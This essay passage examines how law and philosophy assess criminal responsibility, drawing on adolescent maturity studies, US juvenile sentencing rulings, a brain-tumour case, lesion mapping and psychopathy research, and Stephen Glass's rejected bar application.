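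To measure cognitive capacity, the researchers asked people to repeat strings of digits backwards, complete a memory task and produce as many words as they could in a minute. They measured psychosocial maturity in four ways:

- A questionnaire asked how well people resist the influence of friends.
- Another task offered choices between less money now and more money later.
- In a card game, players had to learn to avoid decks that lost money in the long run.
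- In a puzzle that rewards planning, a computer recorded how long people waited before their first move.

Cognitive capacity rose steeply until about sixteen and then changed little. This happened in every country except Jordan. In the combined sample, psychosocial maturity rose in a straight line all the way to thirty, so no single age marks the point where it levels off. In the United States it levelled off in the twenties. In Colombia it improved until the mid-twenties and then declined, while in Jordan and Kenya it had no significant relation to age at all. The gap between the two kinds of maturity therefore seems to be real in most places, but its length probably depends on how a society brings up its young as well as on biology. (The study also compared different people at different ages, so some of the differences may be between generations.)

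These results bear on Scalia's most damaging charge, that the American Psychological Association had contradicted itself. In *Hodgson v. Minnesota* (1990), it had told the Supreme Court that adolescents of fourteen or fifteen reason about moral dilemmas, rules and relationships much as adults do, and concluded that they could decide whether to have an abortion without involving their parents. In Simmons's case, it argued that people under eighteen are too immature for full responsibility.

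Steinberg and several colleagues replied in *Are Adolescents Less Mature Than Adults?* (2009) that the two briefs were about different abilities. A girl considering an abortion can usually take time and consult an adult, while adolescents tend to commit crimes on impulse and with others. The eleven-country results fit this reply fairly well. Icenogle and colleagues suggest two legal boundaries, one at about sixteen for decisions made calmly and another at eighteen or later for decisions made under time pressure, strong emotion or coercion.

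So the two positions can be consistent, but the association is still open to some criticism. Its 1990 brief said that adolescents reason much like adults by fourteen or fifteen, when the abilities in this study were still improving. But the study measured memory and fluency, not moral reasoning, so it tests only part of the brief's claim. Simmons's case is a more serious problem, because he talked about his plan beforehand and had plenty of time to drop it. By the researchers' distinction, this looks more like a calm decision, for which they would treat a sixteen-year-old as an adult. A defender could answer that boasting to friends about a plan is not the same as thinking it over, and that each boast makes it harder to back out. That may well be true, but none of the study's tasks tested it.

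### The brain at seventeen, and at thirty-two

Kennedy's opinion hardly mentioned the brain, but neuroscience soon became central to arguments about young offenders. During childhood and adolescence, the brain removes many little-used connections, and a fatty insulating layer called myelin thickens around the fibres that remain. Gogtay and colleagues (2004) scanned thirteen children every two years and found that the outer layer of the brain matures roughly from back to front. The prefrontal cortex, which lies behind the forehead and supports planning and self-restraint, was among the last regions to mature. The changes continue after eighteen. *Emerging Adulthood, a Pre-adult Life-History Stage* (2020) reviews several studies showing this, including one in which Lebel and Beaulieu examined 103 healthy people aged five to thirty-two and found that the brain's long-distance wiring keeps maturing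 into adulthood.

The *dual-systems model* connects this timetable with behaviour. As *Adolescent Brain Development and Progressive Legal Responsibility in the Latin American Context* (2020) describes it, the brain regions involved in seeking rewards become active earlier than those involved in controlling impulses, so for some years an adolescent can be strongly drawn to a reward without having an adult's ability to resist it. The model is meant to explain results such as those of Gardner and Steinberg (2005), who had 306 people play a driving game in which continuing past a yellow light earned points but risked a crash. Having friends present increased risk-taking much more in adolescents than in adults over twenty-four.

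Critics think the model is too simple. Pfeifer and Allen pointed out in *Arrested Development?* (2012) that scan results conflict. Some studies have found weaker responses to reward in adolescents than in adults, and in others stronger responses went with less risky behaviour. Romer, Reyna and Satterthwaite argued in *Beyond Stereotypes of Adolescent Risk Taking* (2017) that much adolescent risk-taking is exploration by people who lack experience, and that only a minority have serious trouble controlling their impulses. If they are right, that minority may account for much of the average difference between adolescents and adults, and the other seventeen-year-olds have a weaker claim to leniency. The driving-game finding that friends affect adolescents more than adults would still hold even if the model were wrong.

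Lawyers who want a later boundary than eighteen can now cite a study that found a turning point in brain organisation at about thirty-two. In *Topological turning points across the human lifespan*, Mousley, Bethlehem and colleagues (2025) used scans of 3,802 people, from newborns to ninety-year-olds, to map the connections between ninety regions of the brain. They calculated twelve measures of how each network was organised, such as how short the paths between regions were, and averaged them for each year of age. They then compressed these averages into three-dimensional curves in 968 slightly different ways. The curves most often changed direction at about nine, thirty-two, sixty-six and eighty-three.

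The researchers labelled the period from nine to thirty-two "adolescence". The brain's network generally becomes more efficient during this period and less efficient after it. They call thirty-two the strongest turning point because more individual measures change direction then than at any of the others.

The study does not show that a thirty-year-old deserves less blame than a forty-year-old. It did not measure self-control or behaviour towards other people, and a change of direction is not a threshold of competence. By the same measures, the network is most efficient at about twenty-nine. The turning points also depend partly on how the researchers fitted their curves, and the data came mostly from Britain and the United States. Mousley and colleagues say that the move into adulthood depends on culture and history as well as biology.

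Brain evidence can support the claim that adolescents find self-control harder, by showing that the difference is not just laziness or a bad upbringing. But we have to look at their behaviour to learn whether they find it harder and by how much, because we can't tell from a still-changing brain whether a person could have walked away.

### From the average to the defendant

Even perfect evidence about seventeen-year-olds in general would not settle how mature Simmons was. In the eleven-country study, age accounted for only 9% of the variation in psychosocial maturity. To use invented numbers, suppose that twenty-seven-year-olds score an average of 100 on a test of maturity and seventeen-year-olds an average of 95. That gap is close to what the 9% figure would imply for those ages. In each group the scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of people score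 within ten points of their group's average. Suppose also that a score of 85 is enough for full blame.

| Age | Average score | Share scoring 85 or more | Share scoring 100 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seventeen | 95 | 84% | 31% |
| Twenty-seven | 100 | 93% | 50% |

A rule that treats every seventeen-year-old as too immature for full blame would misjudge 84 in every 100. A rule that treats every twenty-seven-year-old as mature enough would misjudge seven in every 100. If we picked one person of each age at random, the seventeen-year-old would be more mature about 36% of the time. Raising the pass mark to 100 would excuse most seventeen-year-olds, but also half the adults. We can't determine from any study where the mark should be, because that depends on how much maturity full blame requires.

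The figures support O'Connor's view, but only if somebody can measure individual maturity well. Suppose the test is typically off by five points in either direction. A boy who scores 87 could then easily have a true score of 82 or 92, and nobody could say confidently whether he had passed.

Real measures have further problems. *Introducing an adolescent cognitive maturity index* describes an attempt to score the maturity of individual adolescents, based on 141 children tested three times between the ages of eleven and eighteen. The researchers used tests of self-restraint, risky choices and emotional processing to estimate a child's age to within about ten months. They treated a child whose estimated age was lower than his real age as less mature than his peers. The score may be useful for studying development, but it only compares a child with others of his age, so it can't establish how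 much maturity blame requires.

Seventeen-year-olds tried for murder are also unrepresentative of their age group. Scalia noted that the studies covered ordinary risky and antisocial behaviour, which many adolescents try, rather than premeditated murder. Adolescents who kill may be less mature than their peers, or just as mature but more callous. Psychologists also usually meet the defendant some time after the crime, when he may have matured considerably.

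The best defence of Kennedy's rule is that courts cannot reliably identify which seventeen-year-olds are mature, and that executing someone who deserved less is a worse mistake than giving a long prison sentence to someone who deserved more. The argument loses some of its force when the punishment is prison, because a parole board can later correct a mistake, but it regains most of it when the sentence rules out parole.

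### Life without parole

The Supreme Court extended Kennedy's reasoning to prison sentences in *Graham v. Florida* (2010). Terrance Graham had taken part in an armed burglary at sixteen and violated his probation at seventeen, and a judge had sentenced him to life without parole. The court banned that sentence for people who were under eighteen at the time of their crime and had not committed homicide. States had to give these offenders a realistic chance to show that they had matured, but did not have to release them.

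For murder, the court chose individual judgement over a fixed rule. Evan Miller was fourteen when he killed a neighbour, and Alabama law made life without parole automatic. In *Miller v. Alabama* (2012), the court held that a judge must consider the offender's youth before imposing that sentence. Between The Lines' *Opposition to U.S. Youth Life Without Parole Sentences Drives Campaign for Reform* lists maturity, home life, disabilities and the offender's own part in the crime among the factors to consider. In 2016 the court applied the ruling to people already in prison, and said that life without parole was only for the rare young murderer whose crime reflected "permanent incorrigibility".

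Many lawyers took this to mean that a judge had to find the defendant permanently incorrigible before imposing the sentence. Brett Jones, who had killed his grandfather at fifteen, argued that no judge had done so in his case. In *Jones v. Mississippi* (2021), the court ruled against him six to three. Justice Sonia Sotomayor called the decision "an abrupt break from precedent" in her dissent, according to The Daily Beast's *Supreme Court Lifts Restrictions on Life Sentences for Juveniles*. After *Jones*, judges must be free to take youth into account, but they need not explain how they weighed it.

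Courts still impose such sentences. *Fla. Justices Uphold ISIS-Radicalized Teen's Sentences* (Quinlan, 2026) reports that in July 2026 Florida's supreme court upheld a double sentence of life without parole for a juvenile murderer radicalised by online propaganda. Later that month, a Georgia judge gave the same punishment to Colt Gray, then sixteen, who had killed two students and two teachers at his high school when he was fourteen. Between The Lines reports that the judge found him permanently incorrigible because of his online obsession with mass shooters. An obsession at fourteen is some evidence of danger but weak evidence about his character at forty, which Kennedy thought experts could not predict.

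Several state courts have moved the other way, using their own constitutions to protect people older than seventeen. Washington's supreme court ruled in 2021 that life without parole could not be automatic for murderers aged nineteen or twenty. Michigan's did the same for eighteen-year-olds in 2022 and for nineteen- and twenty-year-olds in 2025, though judges there may still impose the sentence after considering the offender's youth. Massachusetts's highest court went furthest in January 2024, when it banned life without parole altogether for crimes committed before the age of twenty-one.

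The Massachusetts case shows how odd a boundary at eighteen can look. Sheldon Mattis, who was eighteen, gave a gun to a seventeen-year-old friend, who shot two people, killing one. The friend could apply for parole, but Mattis could not. After hearing from experts, a judge found that people aged eighteen to twenty are much like younger adolescents in their self-control in emotional situations and their susceptibility to friends. The high court accepted this by four votes to three. The findings agree with the gradual rise that Icenogle and colleagues measured, but a gradual rise justifies a boundary at twenty-one no better than one at eighteen, because someone a week past twenty-one could make the same complaint as Mattis.

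Courts are also reconsidering the sentences of people who committed their crimes decades ago. The Associated Press' *Man who killed Dartmouth professors at 17* (2026) reports that a New Hampshire judge gave Robert Tulloch a chance of parole in about twenty years. According to his friend, the two teenagers were bored with their lives and planned to kill strangers, steal their money and move to Australia.

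In Michigan in 1992, sixteen-year-old James Eads shot a seventeen-year-old who was wearing a rival gang's T-shirt. The state's supreme court ruled in July 2026, by six votes to one, that his sentence of fifty to seventy-five years was unconstitutional (Law360, *Michigan Justices Nix Teen's 'Cruel' 50-Year Murder Sentence*, 2026). The dissenting judge complained that the majority had not said how much shorter a lawful sentence would have to be. The court also set rules for when prosecutors can use psychological evidence at resentencing hearings (Jackson, *Michigan high court expands resentencing for youthful offenders, sets psychologist testimony rules*, 2026). Eads is now about fifty. A psychologist who examines him may learn how his character turned out, but can learn very little about how much self-control he had at sixteen.

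## The patient whose conduct changed with a brain tumour

Psychologists usually have to guess how much self-control an offender had at the time of the crime. In one case from Virginia, doctors could twice compare a man's conduct with and without a brain tumour.

The neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow published the case in 2003. Their patient was a forty-year-old schoolteacher who could remember no abnormal sexual urges from most of his life. In 2000 he began collecting pornography, including images of children, and he later made advances to his young stepdaughter. His wife called the police, and a court convicted him of child molestation. CBS News' *Tumor Goes, So Does Bad Behavior* reports that he then failed a treatment programme because he could not stop asking for sexual favours. The day before a judge was due to send him to prison, he went to an emergency room with a headache.

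He was contemplating suicide and feared that he would rape his landlady. According to *From Neuroscience to Law*, he also had trouble with his balance and seemed unconcerned that he had urinated on himself. A scan revealed a tumour pressing on his right orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eye that helps people weigh rewards and restrain themselves. After surgeons removed it, the urges faded. He completed a second programme and moved back in with his family. About a year later the headaches returned, and he secretly began collecting pornography again. The tumour had partly grown back. Surgeons operated again, and the urges subsided.

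This repetition makes the case unusual. Charles Whitman, who killed sixteen people in Texas in 1966, also had a brain tumour, and he had left a note asking for an autopsy to find a physical cause for his violent urges. But *Forensic neuropathology* (2026) recounts that most of the experts involved said nobody could establish a link. No one could remove Whitman's tumour to see whether his conduct changed.

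It is less clear what the tumour did to the schoolteacher. Burns thought it might have released urges he already had. Joyal (2023), in *The Neuroanatomical Bases of Pedophilia*, reviewed 64 cases of sexual behaviour towards children linked to neurological disorders, and argued that they look more like general impulsivity than a new sexual interest. That fits the schoolteacher, who also propositioned his nurses. If Joyal is right, the tumour mainly damaged his control of his conduct and did much less to his understanding of norms. Swerdlow said that the man knew he was doing wrong but did not stop.

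### Knowing a rule and being governed by it

Most people know some rules that have little effect on what they do. A smoker, for example, can often explain exactly why he should quit. To be *governed* by a norm, a person must also be able to act on that knowledge, at least when facing ordinary temptation. The best-known legal test of insanity covers only whether the person has the knowledge.

The test goes back to 1843, when Daniel M'Naghten killed the prime minister's private secretary, apparently mistaking him for the prime minister. M'Naghten believed that the Tories were persecuting him, and a jury found him insane. After a public outcry, the House of Lords asked the judges to state the law. They answered that the insanity defence applies if a "disease of the mind" left the defendant unable to know what he was doing or that it was wrong. A man who strangles his wife believing he is squeezing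 a lemon meets the first part. The schoolteacher meets neither part, so he has no insanity defence under M'Naghten.

Some American courts, including Virginia's, added a defence for people who acted on an irresistible impulse. In 1962 the Model Penal Code, a set of proposals by American lawyers, offered a broader defence for a defendant whose mental disease left him without "substantial capacity" either to appreciate that his conduct was wrong or to conform to the law. The schoolteacher would have had at least an arguable case on the second ground, but nobody knew about his tumour when the court convicted him.

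The usual objection to control tests is that juries cannot apply them. A jury can often tell that a defendant knew he was doing wrong, because he lied about it or hid the evidence. It is much harder to tell whether he could not resist an impulse or just did not. The American Psychiatric Association pressed this point after a jury found John Hinckley, who had shot President Reagan, not guilty by reason of insanity in 1982. Two years later Congress removed the control test from federal law, and several states did the same. The difficulty of judging control is a good reason to demand strong evidence, but it does not justify ignoring that evidence in the rare case where a surgeon can supply it.

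Some patients fit neither kind of test well. Mendez, a neurologist, described four people who had broken the law and had frontotemporal dementia, a disease that damages the front and sides of the brain. They understood their acts and the likely consequences but were not concerned enough to be deterred. All four would count as sane under M'Naghten. They might also count as sane under a control test, since someone who doesn't care about a penalty isn't obviously struggling against anything. The schoolteacher was closer to Frankfurt's unwilling addict, because he was distressed by what he might do.

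### The wedding and the fire

In *Responsibility and Control* (1998), the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza tried to say exactly how much control responsibility requires. They call the process that produces an act, such as ordinary deliberation or a craving, its *mechanism*. On their view, someone is responsible for an act if its mechanism is his own and is moderately responsive to reasons.

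Responsiveness has two parts. *Receptivity* is the ability to recognise reasons, and Fischer and Ravizza require a fairly regular pattern of it. A man who thinks that a price of $1,000 is a good reason not to buy a ticket, but that $2,000 is not, has something wrong with his grasp of reasons. An agent must also recognise some moral reasons. *Reactivity* is the ability to act on the reasons one recognises, and Fischer and Ravizza require much less of it. The same mechanism need only lead the agent to act differently, for a good reason, in at least one possible situation. They believed that a mechanism that can react to one such reason can react to any.

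The schoolteacher was largely receptive, since he knew that his conduct was wrong. He was also somewhat reactive, because the risk of discovery still led him to hide his collection when the urges came back. Yet the prospect of prison did not stop him asking for sexual favours during treatment. He probably met Fischer and Ravizza's low standard for reactivity, at least in the early months, because he would presumably have stopped if a policeman had been in the room.

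Alfred Mele objected that the standard is too low. He imagined a man so afraid of leaving his house that he would miss his daughter's wedding, though he would run outside if the house caught fire. The man reacts to one reason, but it seems harsh to blame him for missing the wedding. The example suggests that reactivity, like an adolescent's self-restraint, is a matter of degree. How much we should blame the schoolteacher then depends on how strong a reason it would have taken to stop him.

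He has a better defence under the other condition, that the mechanism must be his own. Fischer and Ravizza think people take ownership of their ordinary ways of deciding as they grow up, by coming to see themselves as fair targets for praise and blame. This ownership does not extend to a process that someone secretly implants in their brains. Nobody implanted the tumour, but the schoolteacher was just as unaware of it. The defence is weaker for the second episode, because by then he knew what the tumour could do. If he recognised the returning urges as a warning and still put off calling his doctors, he deserves some blame for the delay.

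### Damage in infancy and in adulthood

The schoolteacher had nearly four decades to learn how to behave before the tumour affected his conduct. Anderson and colleagues (1999), at the University of Iowa, studied two people whose brains were damaged before they had much time to learn this. One was run over by a vehicle when she was fifteen months old, and the other had a brain tumour removed at three months. Both had damage only in the prefrontal cortex, and both grew up in stable, middle-class homes with siblings who behaved normally.

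By their early twenties, both had a history of stealing, lying and assaulting people, and neither showed any remorse. Both scored normally on intelligence tests. On moral dilemmas scored by Kohlberg's method, they reasoned mainly about avoiding punishment, as ten-year-olds typically do. In a card game like the one in the eleven-country study, they never learned to avoid the losing decks. Healthy players begin to sweat very slightly before a risky choice, but neither of these patients did.

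Adults whose prefrontal damage came later also do badly at the card game and lack the warning sweat, but they can usually still solve a moral problem described to them. The Iowa team had studied more than twenty-five such adults and found that they generally did not steal or attack people. They were usually the victims of their own poor judgement.

Early damage may therefore prevent someone from learning norms, while later damage only stops him from following them. The woman had hardly responded to punishment since she was three, which would make many ordinary lessons useless. Two patients are too few to establish this difference, although the researchers knew of two older cases that looked similar. If they are right, the woman is less blameworthy than the schoolteacher would be for the same act, because her understanding was impaired as well as her control. Her lack of remorse makes that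 hard to accept, but remorse depends on the understanding she seems never to have acquired.

### What psychopaths know

The Iowa patients resembled psychopaths, who lack remorse and empathy and often exploit other people. The patients' offences, however, were more impulsive and less well disguised. Most psychopaths have no known brain injury. Researchers have long disagreed about whether psychopaths understand morality. If they do not, they fail the first condition of accountability.

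In 1995 the psychologist James Blair gave Turiel's test to ten psychopaths and ten other offenders. The psychopaths did not separate moral rules from conventional ones. Oddly, they tended to treat every rule as moral, saying that none of the acts would be acceptable no matter who permitted it. *Psychopaths and blame* describes a popular but disputed explanation that people without empathy cannot see a victim's suffering as a reason independent of what authorities say. A simpler possibility is that the inmates condemned everything on the list because they hoped it would help them get released.

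Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012) removed that incentive in *Can Psychopathic Offenders Discern Moral Wrongs?* They told 109 imprisoned offenders, with varying levels of psychopathy, that half of the listed acts were wrong even without a rule against them. Anyone who said this of every act would therefore get half the answers wrong. An offender's total psychopathy score did not predict how well he sorted the acts, but his intelligence and his scores on some parts of the psychopathy scale did. The researchers concluded that there was too little evidence to say that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

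Their result undermines Blair's, but an offender could do well on this test just by knowing what other people think. *Beyond Trolleyology* describes a study that tried to separate people's own moral judgements from their knowledge of other people's. It asked some American online workers what they themselves found acceptable and others what society would accept. On both questions, people with more psychopathic traits seemed to answer differently from the rest. M'Naghten requires only knowledge, and an offender who knows that everyone condemns his act probably has enough of it. Strawson would want more, since he thought it makes little sense to resent people who lack a moral sense.

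### Seventeen lesions

In *Lesion network localization of criminal behavior*, Darby, Horn and colleagues (2018) looked for a pattern across seventeen published cases in which the timing suggested that a lesion, or area of brain damage, had contributed to the patient's crimes. Fifteen of the patients had no record of criminal behaviour beforehand, and the other two stopped offending after treatment. Twelve of the seventeen had committed violent crimes.

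The lesions were in different places. Nine were in the middle or lower parts of the frontal lobes, six were in the temporal lobes at the sides of the brain, and two were elsewhere. So the researchers looked for shared connections. They traced each lesion onto a standard map of the brain, then used scans of 1,000 healthy people to find the regions whose activity normally rises and falls with activity at the damaged spot. All seventeen lesions were connected in this way to the same network, which includes the orbitofrontal cortex and the front of the temporal lobes. A comparison group of 63 lesions that had caused other symptoms did not share the pattern, but 23 more cases of crime with less certain timing did.

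This network is connected to regions that are active when healthy people make moral decisions, judge what things are worth or work out what others are thinking. Darby and colleagues found no such link with regions for empathy or for cognitive control, which is the ability to keep to a goal despite distraction or impulse. That seems to count against the view that such patients mainly lose self-control. However, the researchers did not test or scan the patients themselves, so nobody knows which of their abilities were impaired. They also found no difference in connections between the seven lesions from childhood and the ten from adulthood. If the Iowa team was right, the two groups of patients differ greatly in how well they learned moral rules, but the maps do not show this difference.

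In *Lesion network mapping of focal injury-related aggression*, Miller, Lu and colleagues (2026) used the same approach with a larger comparison group. They compared 61 cases of new aggression after brain damage with 716 lesions that had caused other symptoms. The cases formed two groups. In the larger, whose lesion network closely resembled Darby's, 25 of 47 patients had committed crimes, compared with 5 of 14 in the smaller. Miller and colleagues link the larger group to a failure of inhibition, which fits the schoolteacher's case better than Darby's result does. But 29 of the 61 patients had also been in Darby's study, and Miller and colleagues also inferred the loss of self-control from maps of healthy brains.

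Kelley (2025), in *Study Finds Link Between Brain Injury and Criminal Behavior*, describes a study comparing seventeen people who began offending after brain damage with 706 patients who had other symptoms. The offenders' damage most often affected the right uncinate fasciculus, a bundle of fibres that connects the orbitofrontal cortex to a region involved in emotion. Filley (2026), one of the researchers, argues in *Certain Brain Injuries May Be Linked to Violent Crime* that because the damage came before the crimes, it probably contributed to them. He adds that many people with this damage never commit a violent crime, and that most criminals do not have it.

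Figures that Darby's team collected from other studies support this. Only about 9% of people with traumatic brain injuries, and 14% of those with frontal lobe injuries, became violent or committed crimes. The figure reaches 57% in frontotemporal dementia, but that includes shoplifting and traffic offences. An expert told the Science Media Centre, which collects scientists' comments for journalists, that published cases also exaggerate the link, because doctors rarely write up patients whose lesions didn't affect their behaviour.

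### Mr Puppet

Joshua Greene and Jonathan Cohen argued in *For the law, neuroscience changes nothing and everything* (2004) that neuroscience will eventually change how we regard every offender, with or without a tumour. The article has greatly influenced legal scholars, according to *The Selective Allure of Neuroscientific Explanations*. Greene and Cohen accepted that neuroscience doesn't threaten the law's official tests, because these depend only on whether the defendant was rational enough. But they thought that people support retribution, or punishment for its own sake, because they believe the offender's mind could have chosen differently whatever the brain was doing. They predicted that as neuroscience makes the causes of each act easier to see, people will give up this belief and punish only to prevent harm.

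Greene and Cohen imagined a murderer called Mr Puppet. A group of scientists chose his genes and arranged his upbringing so that he would become a criminal. He is perfectly rational, so the law would convict him, yet he seems partly a victim. Greene and Cohen argued that ordinary criminals differ from him only in that nobody planned the forces that shaped them, and that this difference should not affect what they deserve.

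Stephen Morse, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, replies that an action is not excused just because it has a cause. If any of our actions have causes, all of them do, so a rule that causes excuse would excuse everybody. The law excuses people for particular reasons, such as being unable to reason properly or acting under a threat, and evidence about the brain is relevant only when it helps to establish one of those reasons. By this argument, the tumour alone does not excuse the schoolteacher. He has an excuse if it made stopping much harder for him than for other people, and a man who found stopping equally hard without a tumour should have the same excuse.

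Morse is right about current law, and Greene and Cohen largely agree. They disagree about whether ordinary blame depends on a belief in uncaused choices. The Mr Puppet case is weak evidence that it does, since he may seem a victim only because the scientists wronged him. Many people would also excuse the schoolteacher more readily than the other man in Morse's comparison, but Morse can explain most of that. A tumour is good evidence that someone is telling the truth about his difficulty, and the other man would have only his word.

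### A year off the sentence

An experiment with American judges partly supports each side. Aspinwall, Brown and Tabery (2012), in *The double-edged sword*, gave 181 state trial judges a fictional case, based on a real one, about a psychopath convicted of aggravated battery. Some of the judges also read expert testimony about a biological cause of his psychopathy, presented by either the prosecution or the defence. The average sentence was 13.93 years without the biological evidence and 12.83 years with it, according to Time's *My Brain Made Me Do It*. The share of judges who mentioned any mitigating factor rose from about 30% to 48%.

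A reduction of thirteen months suggests that some judges treated a biological cause as a partial excuse, as Greene and Cohen would expect. But the judges still considered him responsible, and even the shorter sentence was long for this crime. Science News' *Psychopaths get time off for bad brains* gives the actual average for non-psychopaths convicted of it as nine years, well below what the judges gave. One expert quoted by the Science Media Centre objected that drug addiction and antisocial personality disorder also have biological bases, and that about half of prisoners have the personality disorder. If biology alone reduced sentences, most prisoners could ask for a shorter one. On Morse's view, the judges should have shortened the sentence only if they learned something new from the testimony about what the man could understand or control.

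Brain evidence can also make an offender seem more dangerous. The Psychologist quotes a judge in the experiment who thought the factors "balance out". Science Trends' *Neurobiological Evidence in Sentencing Decisions* describes a later study by Allen and colleagues (2019), who asked 330 people to sentence a fictional offender. A neurobiological explanation of his disorder led them to choose less time in prison but more time in involuntary hospital treatment than a psychological explanation did, apparently because they blamed him less but feared him more.

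### What a scan can tell a court

Filley reports that lawyers introduced neurological evidence in 12% of murder trials and 25% of death penalty trials between 2014 and 2024. He begins his article with Robert Card, who shot eighteen people dead in Lewiston, Maine, in October 2023. An autopsy found extensive damage to the connecting fibres in Card's brain, and some neurologists suggested that it had contributed to the shooting. Card had killed himself, so nobody could assess his reasoning or self-restraint. Many people with brain injuries harm no one, so we can infer very little from the autopsy alone about how much he was to blame.

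A scan is more useful when people have already noticed a change in someone. The schoolteacher's scan helped explain why he had begun to act so differently in middle age, and made it much less likely that he was inventing an excuse. It also revealed something surgeons could remove, which matters a great deal in deciding between prison and treatment. But the scan does not show how strong his urges were, or whether he could have left the room. To judge that, a court needs to know how he behaved when someone might catch him, what he gave up to get what he wanted, and whether he ever stopped himself or asked for help.

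Scientific American's *How Responsible are Killers with Brain Damage?* similarly argues that the responsibility of Darby's patients depends on whether they really lost the abilities that the maps suggest they lost. In a statement quoted by SciTechDaily, Darby's team said that a lesion cannot settle whether to hold someone legally responsible. The schoolteacher's return home also depended on more than the scan. He went back to live with his stepdaughter only after his doctors had removed the tumour and he had completed a treatment programme.

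## Stephen Glass and the lawyer's licence: good character as a condition of practice

Before the schoolteacher went home, somebody had to predict how he would behave, which is a different question from how much he was to blame. American bar authorities, who license lawyers, also have to predict how applicants will behave. Everyone who wants to practise law must pass an examination and prove good moral character.

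Stephen Glass passed the bar examination in two states but never got a licence in either. According to the Supreme Court of California's *In re Glass* (2014), he invented material for more than forty magazine articles between 1996 and 1998, mostly for *The New Republic*. He started with a made-up quotation, then invented whole stories about people who did not exist, and forged reporter's notes to get past the fact-checkers. When his editor, Charles Lane, doubted a story about a teenage hacker, Glass spent the night making fake business cards and a website, and persuaded his brother to pose as a source. Lane fired Glass, who by then was also studying law in the evenings.

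Glass applied to the New York bar in 2002 and withdrew two years later, after hearing informally that it would reject him. He then applied in California. California's examiners turned him down, but a judge of the State Bar Court found that he had proved good character, and an appeal panel agreed two to one. In January 2014 the state's supreme court overruled both.

### Who has to prove what

In the Bulger trial the prosecution had to prove that two boys knew right from wrong, but a would-be lawyer with a bad past has to prove his own good character. He first offers some evidence of it, which most people can do easily. If the bar replies with evidence of serious dishonesty, he must prove that he has reformed, and the worse the dishonesty, the stronger his proof must be. When the bar wants to discipline someone who already has a licence, it has to prove that the lawyer is unfit. So a doubtful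 record could keep an applicant out of the profession even if it would not be enough to remove a practising lawyer.

The usual justification for requiring good character is that refusing a licence is not a punishment, and that clients suffer if the bar trusts the wrong person. The appeal panel had given Glass the benefit of the doubt wherever the evidence could reasonably be read either way. The Supreme Court of California held that this rule does little for applicants guilty of serious misconduct, who must convince the court that they are "no longer the same person who behaved so poorly in the past". The court meant that Glass's character had to have changed, and that he had to show it by exemplary behaviour over a long period. Locke would still have called him the same person, because he remembered the frauds.

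### Twelve years of therapy

Glass had a good deal of evidence. Two psychiatrists who had treated him since 2005 thought he had become scrupulously honest. Law professors, the judges he had worked for and the former owner of *The New Republic* all supported him. So did the Los Angeles firm where he had been a clerk since 2004, and where he helped homeless clients with problems as basic as personal hygiene. The court gave little weight to most of it:

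| Glass's evidence | The court's objection |
|---|---|
| Twelve years of therapy | It mainly benefited Glass. |
| About 100 handwritten letters of apology | They came years late, and seemed timed to his New York application. |
| A novel about his frauds and a television interview | The novel brought him $175,000, and the interview coincided with its release. |
| Unpaid legal work for poor clients | The profession expects this of every lawyer. |
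| Character witnesses | They cannot prove reform by themselves, and some treated the frauds as old news. |
| Years of good conduct | For much of that time a bar was examining him, and most people behave well when someone is watching. |

It is hard to see what would have satisfied this standard, since a man who openly wants a licence can do very few good deeds that do not also help him to get one. Coe (2014), in *Disgraced Reporter's Bar Snub Raises Transparency Issues*, reported that some lawyers were concerned about how fair and transparent the standard was. The court's treatment of his therapy is especially odd. It accepted that Glass now understood why he had lied and had learned ways to avoid doing it again, which is what a future client would want to know. Whether the therapy also benefited him has no bearing on whether he would deceive her. The judges seem to have been asking partly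 whether he had made amends, which is a question about what he deserved.

The court's case was stronger where it relied on what Glass had said since 1998. He told the New York bar that he had worked with three magazines to identify his fabrications, but he had left this to his lawyer, and Lane had spent weeks checking the articles himself. Lane learned only from the California application that four stories he had never suspected also contained inventions. Another of Glass's articles had quoted an invented source criticising the actor Alec Baldwin's grasp of campaign finance. When a lawyer asked at the 2010 hearing whether the article had harmed Baldwin, Glass replied that Baldwin really did not know much about the subject. Glass also said that he had been too distraught in 1998 to notice that the magazine's list of fabrications was incomplete, but he had earned a B-plus in a law exam within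 a week of losing his job.

These answers are better evidence than the frauds or the therapy, because a lawyer often has something to gain by being less than truthful with a judge, and Glass had just shown how he behaved in that position. They also show that a person can be accountable without being trustworthy. Glass met all five conditions of accountability. He knew that inventing sources was wrong, could have stopped, remembered it, could discuss it at length and had a career to lose. People could fairly blame him because he met these conditions, and the conduct they blamed him for kept him from getting the licence.

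### People who cannot check

California's rules define good character as qualities that include honesty, candour, respect for the law and "observance of fiduciary responsibility", which means putting the client's interests before one's own. Each quality matters because other people have to rely on a lawyer without being able to check what the lawyer tells them. A client whose lawyer says she has no case can usually check this only by paying another lawyer, and a judge cannot investigate every fact in every filing.

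Glass could still work as a supervised clerk after the ruling. He could research the law and draft documents, as long as a licensed lawyer took responsibility for the work. The court pointed out that he wanted to advance from this role to practising independently.

The bar's confidence that it can identify untrustworthy people is much harder to defend. Levin (2015) notes in *The Folly of Expecting Evil* that states began to investigate character systematically in the late nineteenth century, partly in response to an influx of immigrant lawyers. Few applicants now fail; Connecticut turns away one or two a year.

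Levin, Zozula and Siegelman (2015), in *The Questionable Character of the Bar's Character and Fitness Inquiry*, tested whether the information that applicants supply predicts later discipline. They studied 1,343 people who joined the Connecticut bar between 1989 and 1992, and looked for disciplinary action against them up to 2009. Only about 2.4% of all the lawyers admitted in those years were disciplined, typically a decade or more after joining.

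The disciplined lawyers differed somewhat from the others when they applied. About 24% of them had fallen behind on credit accounts, compared with 7% of the rest, and 5.6% had a criminal conviction, compared with 2.1%. But discipline is so rare that even a large difference is of little use in predicting it. At these rates, if the bar had rejected everyone with overdue accounts from a pool of 6,000 applicants, it would have kept out about 34 lawyers who were later disciplined, along with about 420 people who would never have been.

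The researchers then put all the information into a statistical model and counted it as predicting discipline whenever it gave a probability above 50%. It identified two of the 145 disciplined lawyers whose files they could find. That threshold is high for such a rare event, and a lower one would have caught more of them but with many more false alarms. Levin also doubts that the weak signals have much to do with character. Applicants with debts may come from poorer families, attend less prestigious law schools and end up in small firms, where lawyers are more often disciplined for things like neglecting a case or failing to return calls.

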